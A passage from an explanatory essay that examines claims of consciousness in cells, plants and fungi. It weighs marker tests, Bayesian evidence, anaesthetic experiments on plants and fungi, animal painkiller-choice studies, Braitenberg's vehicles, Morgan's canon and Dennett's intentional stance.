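That goes too far, because a neuron could have an experience that the person does not share, just as I do not share yours. Thompson describes a reply of this kind from Reber and Baluška. Much of Reber's research was on implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns without being aware of it. He thinks that the experiences of cells similarly contribute to what a person feels, although the person is aware only of the whole. Thompson compares this with Leibniz's idea that we hear the roar of the sea by hearing every wave, without noticing any one of them.

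This explains how the experiences of cells could remain hidden, but not how those experiences could add up to a single one. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined twelve people who each think of one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and they usually raise it against panpsychism, whose supporters have to explain how particles make up minds. Thompson thinks that believers in sentient cells are slightly better off, because a cell or an organism produces its own boundary, which makes it a natural candidate for a single subject. But even if we know which things are single subjects, we still do not know how small subjects could combine into a larger one.

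Baluška and colleagues suggest that each cell has its own field of information, and that these fields overlap to form a shared one that lets the cells coordinate their responses. But coordination does not by itself create a new conscious subject, just as musicians can play in time without their orchestra hearing anything that they don't.

The claim by Reber's group that a mind is the combined consciousness of individual cells is also hard to reconcile with the human brain. People can remain conscious after losing much of the cerebellum, which contains a great many neurons. In dreamless sleep, the brain's cells stay alive and active, but the person seems to experience nothing. A person's experience must therefore depend on how certain neurons interact. To explain which interactions matter, the cellular theory would need an account much like the brain-based theories it was meant to replace.

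It is not clear how many conscious subjects there would be in a fungus or slime mould. Baluška and colleagues mention a single fungal spore with about 35,000 nuclei. They think one nanobrain in the outer membrane of such cells controls the many smaller ones around the nuclei, but they do not explain whether this makes one subject or thousands. Slime moulds can also fuse, so if each is a single subject, two subjects would become one whenever this happened.

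### Does a gradual origin require experience all the way down?

A property can evolve gradually without having been there from the start. Reber's view that experience goes back to the first cells therefore does not follow from the fact that evolution usually works in small steps. For example, Reber and colleagues list flight among the abilities that had precursors in ancient bacteria, but those precursors were not a weak form of flight.

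Experience may have developed gradually from sensing, memory and electrical signals that were useful long before any organism felt anything. Flight offers a comparison. Suppose the lift from an animal's forelimbs rose steadily over a million generations, from nothing to its full body weight. Each generation would differ from its parents by only a millionth of that weight, and nobody could name the first animal that flew, yet the earliest ancestors could not fly at all. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) defends a similar view of experience, on which single cells can sense but sentience came later.

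Defenders of the cellular theory could object that lift comes in any amount, whereas experience is either present or absent, since even a faint pain is a pain. If so, some organism must have been the first to have experiences, although its parents had none. That would be surprising but not impossible, because gradual changes can have abrupt effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes at a particular temperature.

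Godfrey-Smith denies that there has to be a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious beings. He thinks that what happens inside an animal can be more or less experiential, so whether it is conscious may have no yes-or-no answer. He still thinks bacteria are not conscious, though not confidently. While writing *Metazoa* (2020), he kept asking himself why minimal cognition should not bring minimal sentience with it.

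Life probably began gradually too. Membranes, metabolism and heredity may not have appeared together, and the synthetic bubble shows that a system can have some features of life without others. If the lack of a clear boundary means that experience could not have begun with early nervous systems, then experience could not have begun with the first cells either. Applied consistently, the argument would extend to molecules and lead to panpsychism, but Reber's group restricts consciousness to living things.

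Reber admits that his theory also requires a miracle, though he considers it a very small one. A miracle in a cell may be easier to investigate than one in a brain, because a cell has fewer parts, but the step from no experience to some experience is just as large.

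## Which tests could reveal experience, and what do anaesthetics show?

Most researchers search for consciousness by starting with humans and working outwards, an approach Reber's group objects to. In this marker method, researchers compare cases where people report an experience with similar cases where they report none, then look for the differences, or markers, in creatures that cannot report anything. Some markers come from theories of consciousness, but people who disagree about the theories can still agree on a marker.

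*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) reviews the tests that researchers have built from such markers. In one, doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. The patient passes if their brain activity resembles that of healthy people who follow the same instruction. In another, a magnetic pulse disturbs the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record how complex the brain's response is. Researchers set the pass mark using results from people who can respond.

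Neither test works on a fungus. The first requires following instructions, which a fungus cannot do. For the second, an experimenter could disturb a mycelium with a pulse and calculate the complexity of its electrical response, but nobody knows what level of complexity would indicate experience in anything other than a brain.

A test for consciousness has low specificity if unconscious systems often pass it, and low sensitivity if conscious ones often fail it. Bayne and colleagues stress that specificity depends on who takes the test. Following commands is a reliable sign of consciousness in most human patients, but it may not be in some AI systems. Even in humans there are doubtful cases. Some people walk or clench a fist on request during an epileptic absence seizure, although it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious.

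It is also hard to check whether a test detects consciousness itself or something that usually accompanies it, such as the ability to report. With brain-injured patients, doctors can at least see whether those who pass are more likely to recover full consciousness. Researchers can't check a test this way in fungi, because a fungus will never recover and report whether it experienced anything.

Bayne and colleagues propose to get around this by treating consciousness as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has noticed it. People recognised gold, for example, by its colour, weight and softness long before they knew about atoms, and atomic theory later showed which of those signs could mislead. Brown, Paul and Birch summarise how this would work for consciousness in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Researchers would start with every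 test that seems reasonable, see which give matching results, look for a mechanism that explains the match, improve the tests and repeat.

Bayne and colleagues would begin with difficult human cases, such as babies and people with brain injuries, and then move on to animals and artificial systems. Brown and colleagues ask whether that is the right place to start. In their reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues are not sure how far the two groups disagree. Either way, fungi would come late, and few of the tests would apply to them. If the tests stopped agreeing at that point, researchers could not tell whether fungi lacked experience or had a kind that the tests missed.

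### Criteria made for animals

In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues at the London School of Economics assessed octopuses, crabs and related animals for the British government. They used eight criteria for sentience, most of them related to pain. The table simplifies these criteria and applies them to ciliates and fungi.

| Criterion | Ciliate or fungus |
|---|---|
| Has nociceptors, nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli | No |
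| Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | No |
| Has connections between the two | No |
| Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to harm | Possibly, in a loose sense |
| Weighs harm against reward | Perhaps, in a simple form |
| Protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound | Nobody has shown it |
| Learns associations | Probably, in *Paramecium* |
| Values painkillers when injured | Nobody has shown it |

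Birch's team regarded meeting seven or more criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, and meeting five or six as strong evidence. Octopuses reached the higher level and true crabs the lower. A ciliate that met all five criteria that don't mention nerves or brains would therefore score as well as a crab. But the team designed the list for animals with nervous systems, in which behaviour and anatomy support each other as evidence. The same behaviour is weaker evidence without the anatomy.

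A short description such as "trades off harm against reward" may cover very different processes. When *E. coli* meets an attractant and a repellent together, both act on the same enzyme, and the cell responds to their combined effect. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that slime moulds will enter bright light, which harms them, if the food there is rich enough. A crab that gives up a good shelter to escape a shock also fits the description, but it may be doing something much more elaborate.

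The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in 2024 that lists of markers cannot settle which animals are conscious. Her example is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons but shows many of the usual markers. Researchers can accept that the worm is conscious, reject those markers, or, as Andrews prefers, stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She thinks a reliable test requires a well-supported theory of consciousness, and that researchers are more likely to find such a theory if they assume that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ.

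This is a proposal about how to do research, and assuming that a worm is conscious does not show that it is. The assumption may well be useful for worms, because researchers know every neuron in *C. elegans* and can compare its nervous system with those of other animals. It is less clear why the assumption should stop at animals. Taken literally, it covers sponges, which have no neurons. Someone who assumes that sponges are conscious needs a reason not to assume the same about fungi, which are more closely related to animals than plants are.

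### How much should a marker count?

A simple rule from probability theory shows how much a marker should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(marker if conscious) / P(marker if not)

The prior odds are the odds that an organism is conscious before anyone looks for the marker, and the posterior odds are the odds after they find it. P(marker if conscious) is the probability that the organism would show the marker if it had experiences, and P(marker if not) is the probability that it would show the marker anyway. If these two probabilities are equal, finding the marker doesn't change the odds.

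Suppose someone gives a ciliate a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, which is odds of 1 to 99. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two markers. The first is moving away from harm, which systems without minds also often do. The second, giving up food to obtain a painkiller but only when injured, is much rarer.

| | Moves away from harm | Gives up food for a painkiller when injured |
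|---|---|---|
| P(marker if conscious) | 95% | 40% |
| P(marker if not) | 80% | 2% |
| First probability divided by second | 1.19 | 20 |
| Chance of consciousness if the marker is present | 1.2% | 17% |
| Chance of consciousness if the marker is absent | 0.25% | 0.6% |

Moving away from harm hardly raises the probability of experience, even though nearly every conscious organism does it. The painkiller marker raises the probability from 1 to 17 per cent, although most conscious organisms in this example would fail to show it. A marker is strong when it seldom appears without experience. In this example, failing to show the painkiller marker lowers the probability less than failing to move away from harm, because a conscious organism could easily lack the painkiller marker.

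A long list of weak markers may also provide less evidence than it seems to. Ten independent markers as weak as the first would raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, but the markers are unlikely to be independent. If one chemical pathway makes a cell retreat, contract and release a warning substance, counting those three effects separately would exaggerate the evidence.

People who apply the rule can still disagree. Someone who started at 50 per cent would reach 95 per cent after finding the rare marker, while the sceptic would reach 17 per cent. They might also disagree about P(marker if not). Most researchers would estimate it from bacteria, plants and other organisms they consider unconscious. Reber's group thinks every living thing is conscious, so it would have to estimate it from machines and droplets.

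### What a body can do without feeling

Severed spinal cords are a better comparison, because they are made of the same living tissue as the rest of the nervous system. Mallatt and colleagues cite experiments in which a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, learned to keep a leg raised. James Grau, Douglas Barstow and Robin Joynes published the original experiments in 1998. As a control, they paired each rat that received a shock when its leg dropped with another that received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position.

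Only the rats whose leg position controlled the shocks learned to keep their legs up. The shocks alone were not enough, so the cord must have detected the connection between the leg's position and the shocks. The partners failed to learn even when the researchers later gave them control over the shocks. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect, which psychologists called "learned helplessness", in dogs that could not escape shocks. A few inches of spinal cord can behave in a way comparable to a dog that we would naturally describe as having given up in despair.

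An isolated spinal cord can learn from the results of its own movements, though most researchers think it feels nothing. If they are right, such learning is a weaker marker of experience than it seems, unless the marker requires entirely new behaviour, which the cord did not learn.

Humans also respond to harm without awareness, and not only through withdrawal reflexes. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, explain that parts of the brainstem raise general alertness and prepare the body for fight or flight, while stress hormones rise. They classify all these reactions as non-conscious, even though pain usually accompanies them. They add that surgeons may remove organs without anaesthesia from brain-dead donors, who can still move their limbs by reflex.

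Anaesthetists nevertheless rely on some of these reactions. Deverett (2023), in *Anesthesia for non-traditional consciousness*, describes three ways they judge what a patient is experiencing: talking to the patient, monitoring the brain activity that supports consciousness, and watching for effects of experience, such as a faster heartbeat or higher blood pressure. Once drugs have sedated and paralysed the patient, only the last two are possible, and brain monitors are often poor at detecting pain.

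Deverett suggests looking for something like a stress response in unfamiliar organisms, since stress has recognisable features throughout biology. A racing heart is a reasonable warning sign in a patient who could talk about pain an hour earlier. In a fungus, however, a stress response is weak evidence of experience because such responses are so widespread. Heat makes almost every kind of cell produce protective proteins, including human cells growing in a dish.

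### Ether and the sensitive plant

Anaesthetics seem to offer a more direct test. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard tried ether on *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The leaves stopped folding in the vapour and recovered in fresh air. According to *Touch, light, wounding* (Pavlovič, 2024), Bernard concluded in 1878 that "what is alive must sense and can be anaesthetized, the rest is dead". Charles Darwin had already seen ether and chloroform stop the movements of two carnivorous plants, the sundew and the Venus flytrap.

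In *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements, affect endocytic vesicle recycling* (2018), Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues revived this research with cameras, microscopes and electrodes. Mimosa leaves, pea tendrils, sundews and Venus flytraps stopped moving under anaesthetics. They lost both their responses to touch and their spontaneous movements, such as the slow circling that helps a tendril find support. In the flytrap, ether abolished the action potentials that normally make the trap close. Cress seeds germinated less well, and the seedlings accumulated less chlorophyll.

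One of the researchers was František Baluška, from Reber's group. The study concludes only that plants are sensitive to several chemically unrelated anaesthetics and could help scientists study how these drugs work. A later article, *Anaesthetics and plants*, notes that anaesthesia makes humans lose awareness and suggests that the same could happen in plants.

Anaesthetics make plants reversibly unresponsive. Because they make people both unresponsive and unconscious, also reversibly, some people argue that plants probably lose consciousness too, and so must have had it. But the experiments establish only that plants stop responding. They don't show whether plants also lose an experience, which is what they were supposed to find out.

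### Why ether affects almost everything

Kelz and Mashour (2019), in *The Biology of General Anesthesia from Paramecium to Primate*, report that volatile anesthetics, which people inhale as vapours, disrupt organisms from bacteria and yeast to plants and humans. The effective doses differ by only about a factor of ten. Researchers have spent decades looking for a single anesthetic target that all these organisms share.

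Researchers have found many targets for anaesthetics. The drugs dissolve in the fatty membranes around cells and lodge in greasy pockets inside proteins, which may make the proteins less flexible. They alter the channels that let charged atoms into and out of cells, including a sodium channel in bacteria. They also destabilise the fibres that give cells their shape and interfere with mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. No single mutation makes an animal completely immune to anaesthetics.

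Anaesthetics bind to luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and slow it down even in a test tube without any cells. The enzyme's sensitivity to different anaesthetics follows the same pattern as that of animals, across a millionfold range of strength. Nobody thinks the enzyme is conscious, so a response to anaesthetics isn't enough to show that something has experiences.

A living thing would almost certainly respond to ether whether or not it were conscious, so the response is almost no evidence of consciousness. Draguhn and colleagues make the same point by noting that if antidepressants changed a plant's chemistry, nobody would conclude that the plant had been depressed.

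Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied ether's effects on the Venus flytrap in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, using plants with a protein that glows when calcium enters their cells. Normally, bending a trigger hair causes a burst of calcium at the base of the hair. The calcium signal then spreads over the trap together with an action potential. Two action potentials close the trap.

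The researchers bent a hair once a minute while exposing the trap to ether. After two minutes, the calcium wave reached only the area around the hairs. Two minutes later, touch still set off a calcium burst at the base of the hair, about as strong as before, but the wave no longer left the hair. The wave began to return about seven minutes after the researchers let in fresh air and recovered fully about four minutes after that.

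Scherzer and colleagues suspect that ether acts on a channel resembling the glutamate receptors in animal brains. Pavlovič warns that the effect may be indirect, and describes similar results in thale cress. When researchers wounded one leaf under ether, its defences still switched on to about a quarter of the normal level, but the signal did not reach other leaves. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2026) reports that ether also stops thale cress from bending towards light, by disrupting the redistribution of auxin, a hormone that controls growth.

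A defender of plant consciousness could point out that parts of the human brain also interact less under anaesthesia. Kelz and Mashour suggest that anaesthetics may disrupt the exchange of information in every organism, whether between neurons or molecules. They therefore define anaesthesia as disconnection from the environment, which covers both an anaesthetised person and a *Paramecium* that has stopped swimming.

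But Draguhn and colleagues note that some anaesthetised patients are disconnected from their surroundings while still conscious, having something like a dream. An anaesthetic can therefore stop a person from responding without ending their experience. If this can happen even in humans, we can infer very little from a plant's lack of movement about whether it has lost an experience.

### Different drugs, different effects

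If anaesthetics removed the same thing in people and plants, we would expect a drug that removes it in people to remove it in plants too. But ketamine did not stop the Venus flytrap from closing, and in thale cress it weakened and shortened electrical signals without stopping them from spreading. Pavlovič's chemical explanation is that the corresponding plant proteins lack two of the amino acids that hold ketamine in the human receptor.

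Lidocaine, by contrast, leaves people fully conscious when dentists use it to numb part of the mouth, yet it stops *Mimosa* from folding its leaves when the plant absorbs it through its roots. It has no such effect on the flytrap. In people it works mainly by blocking a type of sodium channel that plants lack, so *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* suggests that it acts on something else in *Mimosa*, such as other channels or the membrane. A drug's effects on plants seem to depend on which molecules it can bind, not on whether it makes people unconscious.

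A drug can make an animal unconscious without reaching every cell. Kelz and Mashour describe experiments in which researchers produced general anaesthesia in rodents by injecting small amounts of anaesthetic into a cluster of several thousand neurons in their brainstems. In *From molecule to oblivion*, Baron and Devor argue that many surgical anaesthetics also cause unconsciousness by acting through a small number of neurons rather than suppressing the whole brain.

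Other researchers think the effects on wider networks matter more. But even if Baron and Devor are only partly right, anaesthetics do not make an animal unconscious through their general effect on cells, since nearly all the cells in those rodents received little or none of the drug. This finding, like dreamless sleep, is hard to reconcile with the view that a mind is the combined experience of conscious cells.

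The evidence on fungi is much thinner. *Fungi anaesthesia* (Adamatzky and Gandia, 2022) reports ten experiments in which oyster fungus growing on hemp pads stopped producing most of its electrical spikes in chloroform vapour. In nine of them, the container stayed closed for more than three or four days and the fungus never recovered, so it had probably died. In the tenth, the researchers removed the chloroform after 16 hours, and spikes reappeared about 60 hours later at less than a third of their original size.

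Adamatzky and Gandia hope such work might show how "non-neuron awareness" changes under narcotics. Yet nine failures to recover and one partial recovery look more like poisoning than anaesthesia. Recording chloroform's effect on damp hemp without fungus would also show how much of the change came from the electrodes and the material. Even if the fungus recovered fully every time, this would only match the evidence from plants.

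Some plants produce anaesthetic chemicals, including ethylene, which they release under stress. Baluška has suggested that they might do this to relieve their own pain. Draguhn and colleagues say the idea may deserve investigation, but note that ethylene is a plant hormone that also controls growth and ripening in unstressed plants. Robinson and colleagues add that when a broken cell releases its drugs, as in the opium poppy, barriers protect the living cells around it.

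None of this shows that plants feel nothing. The title of Draguhn and colleagues' article ends "no pain, no brain, and therefore no consciousness", but that conclusion assumes that experience requires a brain. The anaesthetic experiments do not support that assumption, because an organism that felt something without a brain would respond to ether much as plants do.

### Paying for relief

Painkillers can be more informative when an animal can choose whether to take them. In 2000 Danbury and colleagues gave broiler chickens two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate a larger share of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most. Their choice of feed depended on how badly they were injured, whereas ether simply stops a flytrap from moving.

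Other experiments measure what an animal will give up. Rats prefer dark places to bright ones. Christopher LaBuda and Perry Fuchs placed rats with a damaged nerve in a box that was half dark and half light. They pressed a thin filament against the injured paw when the rat was in the dark half, and against the other paw when it was in the light half. The rats began to spend more time in the light, which protected the sore paw but meant giving up the darkness they preferred. Morphine and gabapentin, another drug for nerve pain, reduced this shift.

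In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported an experiment on octopuses that added a control. Octopuses avoided a chamber they had previously liked if they had spent time there after an injection of acid. When octopuses with the same injury received lidocaine in a particular chamber, they later preferred that chamber. The control group, uninjured octopuses given lidocaine, developed no such preference. The drug was therefore not attractive in itself, and the injured animals seem to have valued the relief it gave.

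These experiments are more convincing evidence of experience than a reflex that weakens under a painkiller. Morphine delays the tail flick even in rats with a severed spinal cord, so that effect could easily occur without experience. To pass the choice tests, an animal has to connect a place or a colour with relief, remember it and act on it later, giving up something else it wants. According to Draguhn and colleagues, cephalopods and many arthropods are the only invertebrates that meet the behavioural criteria for pain, which include giving themselves painkillers.

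Even so, the choice tests do not prove that an animal feels pain. Lidocaine stops nerves from carrying the signal of an injury, and an animal that weighed its options without feeling anything would also change its behaviour if that signal weakened. An engineer could build a robot that gave up charging time to have a damaged sensor repaired. The evidence is strong in rats because their brains also resemble ours, and because drugs that relieve pain in people change rats' choices as we would expect if the rats were in pain.

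### A test for a ciliate or a fungus

A similar experiment might be possible with a ciliate such as *Paramecium*. Human painkillers may have nothing to bind to in a ciliate, so researchers would first need to find a compound that weakens the cell's response to injury without slowing its movement. They could then slightly injure some cells and give them the compound under one pattern of light and plain water under another.

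The researchers would later wash the cells, move them to a clean dish with fresh fluid, and let them choose between the two light patterns, with food only under the one that had not brought relief. Cells that had learned to value relief should sometimes give up the food. Uninjured cells given the same compound should not, and neither should injured cells given it at times unrelated to the light. The fresh fluid would prevent a dispute over leftover chemicals like the one that followed Beatrice Gelber's experiments.

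A single success could still be a special-purpose reaction to one kind of injury. The evidence would be stronger if the cells gave up different things, such as food or a favourable temperature, to avoid several unrelated harms, and if they could do so in response to signals their ancestors had never encountered. Cells could easily evolve a separate chemical response to each common danger, but they are less likely to have evolved responses to arbitrary combinations.

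Researchers should also give people an equivalent task with signals too brief to see. If people learned to choose relief without noticing the signals, then even humans would not need awareness to pass. A simulated cell that passed would also raise P(marker if not), so a real cell would have to meet a higher standard.

A fungus would need a slower version of the test. Researchers could grow one mycelium across several compartments and repeatedly pair a harmless signal, such as dim blue light, with damage to one part. They could then shine the light on a distant part that had never been damaged and see whether that part gave up a block of wood to avoid the light. As a control, other fungi would receive the same light and damage at unrelated times. The researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that a warning chemical had spread through the threads and made the whole fungus more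 sensitive to light.

Researchers would also need to say in advance what they were testing. If the distant part responded only while connected to the damaged part, that would suggest the network works as a whole. If it responded equally well on its own, the fungus might contain many separate learners. Neither result would show whether there were any subjects of experience, but either would narrow down where to look for them.

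Failing the test would be evidence against experience only if a conscious ciliate or fungus would probably have passed. A cell that could not detect the light, or was too damaged to swim, would fail whether or not it felt anything. So the researchers would first have to show that the cells could move normally, detect the signals and learn something simpler about them.

Supporters of cellular consciousness would also have to predict the results of these tests in advance. Suppose someone who gives ciliates a 50 per cent chance of being conscious predicts that conscious ciliates would pass a test 80 per cent of the time and unconscious ones only 2 per cent. If well-prepared cells then failed, that person's estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. Reber's group could make such a prediction, because it holds that feelings guide what cells do. Someone who believes that a fungus has experiences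 that make no difference to its behaviour cannot predict any result, so no behavioural experiment could count against that belief.

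## Does finding a simple mechanism show that there is no mind?

People who watch *E. coli* gather around a drop of sugar naturally think that the bacteria want it. A diagram of the proteins involved suggests that they don't, because every step from receptor to motor is ordinary chemistry. Each of these conclusions rests on an argument.

The argument from behaviour:

1. Bacteria behave as if they had minds.
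2. Anything that behaves as if it had a mind has one.
3. So bacteria have minds.

The argument from mechanism:

1. A simple physical mechanism fully explains what bacteria do.
2. If a simple physical mechanism fully explains what something does, that thing has no mind.
3. So bacteria have no minds.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise, and premise 2 is the doubtful one in both. "Mind" can mean either beliefs and desires or experience. A simple mechanism is much better evidence against beliefs and desires than against experience.

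### Vehicles that look afraid

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy machines that seem to have feelings. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the same side, and more light makes that motor run faster.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor receives more light than the right. The left wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as it reaches darker places. Smart (2020) explains in *Planet Braitenberg* that Braitenberg expected people to see this vehicle as a "coward". If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swings towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. It now looks "aggressive". Braitenberg got two more characters by making light slow the motors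 down.

| Wires | Effect of light on the motors | What the vehicle does | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | Speeds them up | Turns away from the lamp | Cowardly |
| Crossed | Speeds them up | Turns towards the lamp and hits it | Aggressive |
| Same side | Slows them down | Turns towards the lamp and stops, facing it | Loving |
| Crossed | Slows them down | Lingers near the lamp, facing away, and may leave for another | Exploring |

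These vehicles are counterexamples to the premise that anything that behaves as if it had a mind has one. They have no memory, so they do even less than *E. coli*. Anyone who insists that the first vehicle is afraid would also have to accept that swapping two wires turns its fear into rage.

We learn less about animals from the vehicles. Smart quotes two other researchers, who point out that a machine that reproduces a behaviour provides only a possible explanation of it, and that nature may use different principles. A woodlouse that hurries out of the light may work like the cowardly vehicle or quite differently, and biologists have to look inside it to find out. Braitenberg thought designing a mechanism is easier than working out how nature produces the same behaviour. Shalizi, who reviewed the book, takes this to suggest that natural mechanisms may be less complicated than they seem.

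### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have a rule, called Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could explain it. The rule dates from 1894, when Conwy Lloyd Morgan published *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, but an onlooker might have thought that it understood latches.

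The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes Morgan's warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". It would often be simpler, for example, to assume that a dog thinks as we do. Many researchers nevertheless treat Morgan's canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has shown that simplicity can favour attributing the higher mental faculty. If humans and chimpanzees solve a problem in similar ways, it may be simpler to suppose that one mental ability evolved in their common ancestor than that two different abilities evolved separately. This argument gives little support to the idea that fungi have minds. Their behaviour resembles ours only in a very abstract way, and the ancestor we share with them was also an ancestor of sponges. If experience began in that ancestor,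 sponges either have experiences too or lost the capacity.

The canon is also unclear about what researchers should do when the evidence fits both explanations. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes several versions. On a conservative reading, researchers should accept the lower explanation, so they would conclude that a bacterium feels nothing. On a more restrained reading, they should only refrain from accepting the higher explanation, which would leave open whether the bacterium feels anything.

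Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" to accept a lower explanation merely because someone has thought of one. He also rejects the restrained version, because it guards against only one kind of mistake. Psychologists once assumed, without good evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. When Karl von Frisch began studying honeybees, the cautious explanation was that they followed the scent of returning foragers. He took decades to establish that bees dance to tell each other where food is, and Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would have missed this if he had accepted the cautious explanation at the start.

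Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with evidentialism, the rule that we should accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether they are higher or lower. The evidence can include anatomy as well as behaviour. For example, he thinks fruit flies probably cannot reflect on their own thoughts because their brains are so small. This seems a better rule for simple organisms because it allows for evidence against a mind without treating every chemical explanation as such evidence.

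Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, argue that Morgan had a better case for the canon than philosophers have recognised. He assumed that any organism with a higher faculty also has a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces a behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think the higher one evolved. This argument would count against feelings in bacteria if feelings evolved later than the chemistry, but Arthur Reber's group holds that feelings were there from the first cell.

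### Treating a thing as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a sharp line between things that really have beliefs and things we merely treat as having them. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it is designed to do, as when we rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

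The intentional stance works well for people and most mammals, and to some extent for much simpler things. A clam stays shut until it "believes" the danger has passed. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning "wants" the best route to the ground but can be tricked into taking another. By the same method, a bacterium keeps swimming because it "believes" there is more food ahead and "wants" it.

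Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a system starts to have real beliefs. He says that working out which of these systems really have them would be a "Sisyphean labor" unless someone settled the question by decree. His example is a thermostat that somebody gradually improves. At first, its internal state is about the temperature only because of what it is attached to, and the same device could control the water level if it were attached to a water tank instead. It is then given an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, its internal states suit fewer other jobs, until it is hard to say what they could be about except the heat in the room.

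On this view, beliefs are more than an observer's interpretation. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares them to patterns in a picture of 900 dots. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits, but if the dots alternate in blocks of ten black and ten white, a short rule describes them all. Suppose nine dots break the rule. Identifying each one takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions add about 90 bits, and the full description is still far shorter than the list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone notices it. Similarly, "She wants to catch the train" sums up many movements, with some exceptions.

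A lectern fails this test. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and predict from this that it will stay put. But we already knew that it wouldn't move, so attributing the belief and desire to it doesn't help us predict anything new.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but wants a stricter test, which would exclude thermostats. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The same signal always produces the same movement, so we can explain the behaviour without saying that the creature wants food. Another animal might dig, climb or chase, depending on the situation, and its actions might have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food. Its desire for food explains these actions together, whereas a chemical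 description would treat them as unrelated. Bennett calls the requirement that a mental explanation unite behaviour in this way the unity condition.

*E. coli* does badly on this test. It responds to any attractant in the same way, by tumbling later. It will even swim towards a chemical it cannot use as food, if the chemical fits the right receptor. Saying that it wants food therefore adds little to the chemical description. So a simple mechanism can be good evidence that an organism lacks beliefs and desires, and Bennett quotes a passage in which Dennett agrees.

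Beliefs in Dennett's sense are patterns in what a system does, but experience is different. Knowing how well "it wants food" predicts a bacterium's movements does not tell us whether there is something it is like to be the bacterium.

### What would sentience add?

Woodruff applies the argument from mechanism to sentience itself, using Reber's own assumptions. Reber holds that sentience is real and consists of biological mechanisms. If it is also not epiphenomenal (a by-product that affects nothing), it must have a function. Woodruff argues that if bacteria are sentient, their sentience should therefore be apparent in the machinery of chemotaxis. He reviews the genes for the receptor, for the proteins that relay its signal, and for the motor, which requires about 30. Together these parts seem sufficient to explain the behaviour, so he sees no reason to add sentience.

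Woodruff also looks for continuity between bacteria and animals. Animals as different as fruit flies and humans share Hox genes, which control how body segments develop. If we had inherited sentience from bacteria, he would expect similar continuity, but the genes for bacterial chemotaxis are not widespread in this way. This is evidence against the idea that human feelings descend from chemotaxis in particular. It is weaker evidence against Reber's theory as a whole, because sentience might depend instead on other machinery that bacteria and animals share, such as some ion channels.

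Woodruff concludes only that sentience is unnecessary, whereas Robinson and colleagues make the stronger claim that the equations for chemotaxis leave "no place" for it. No term in Barkai and Leibler's equation for methylation stands for a feeling, but the same is true of the standard equations for a nerve impulse.

### Humans have mechanisms too

When someone touches a hot pan, heat opens channels in the nerve endings of their hand. Impulses travel to the spinal cord and brain, and other impulses make the person pull their arm back and cry out. As far as anyone knows, every step has a physical cause. If a complete physical explanation excluded experience, nobody would ever have felt a burn. According to this parity objection, if the argument from mechanism showed that bacteria have no minds, it would also show that we have none.

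One reply is to deny that human behaviour has a complete physical explanation. A few philosophers still think that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain, so Bennett is slightly wrong to write that nobody today believes that some human movements lack a chemical explanation. If those philosophers were right, the absence of gaps in the chemistry of *E. coli* would be a good reason to think that no such mind acted on the bacterium. But neuroscientists have not found a gap in the chemistry of the human brain either.

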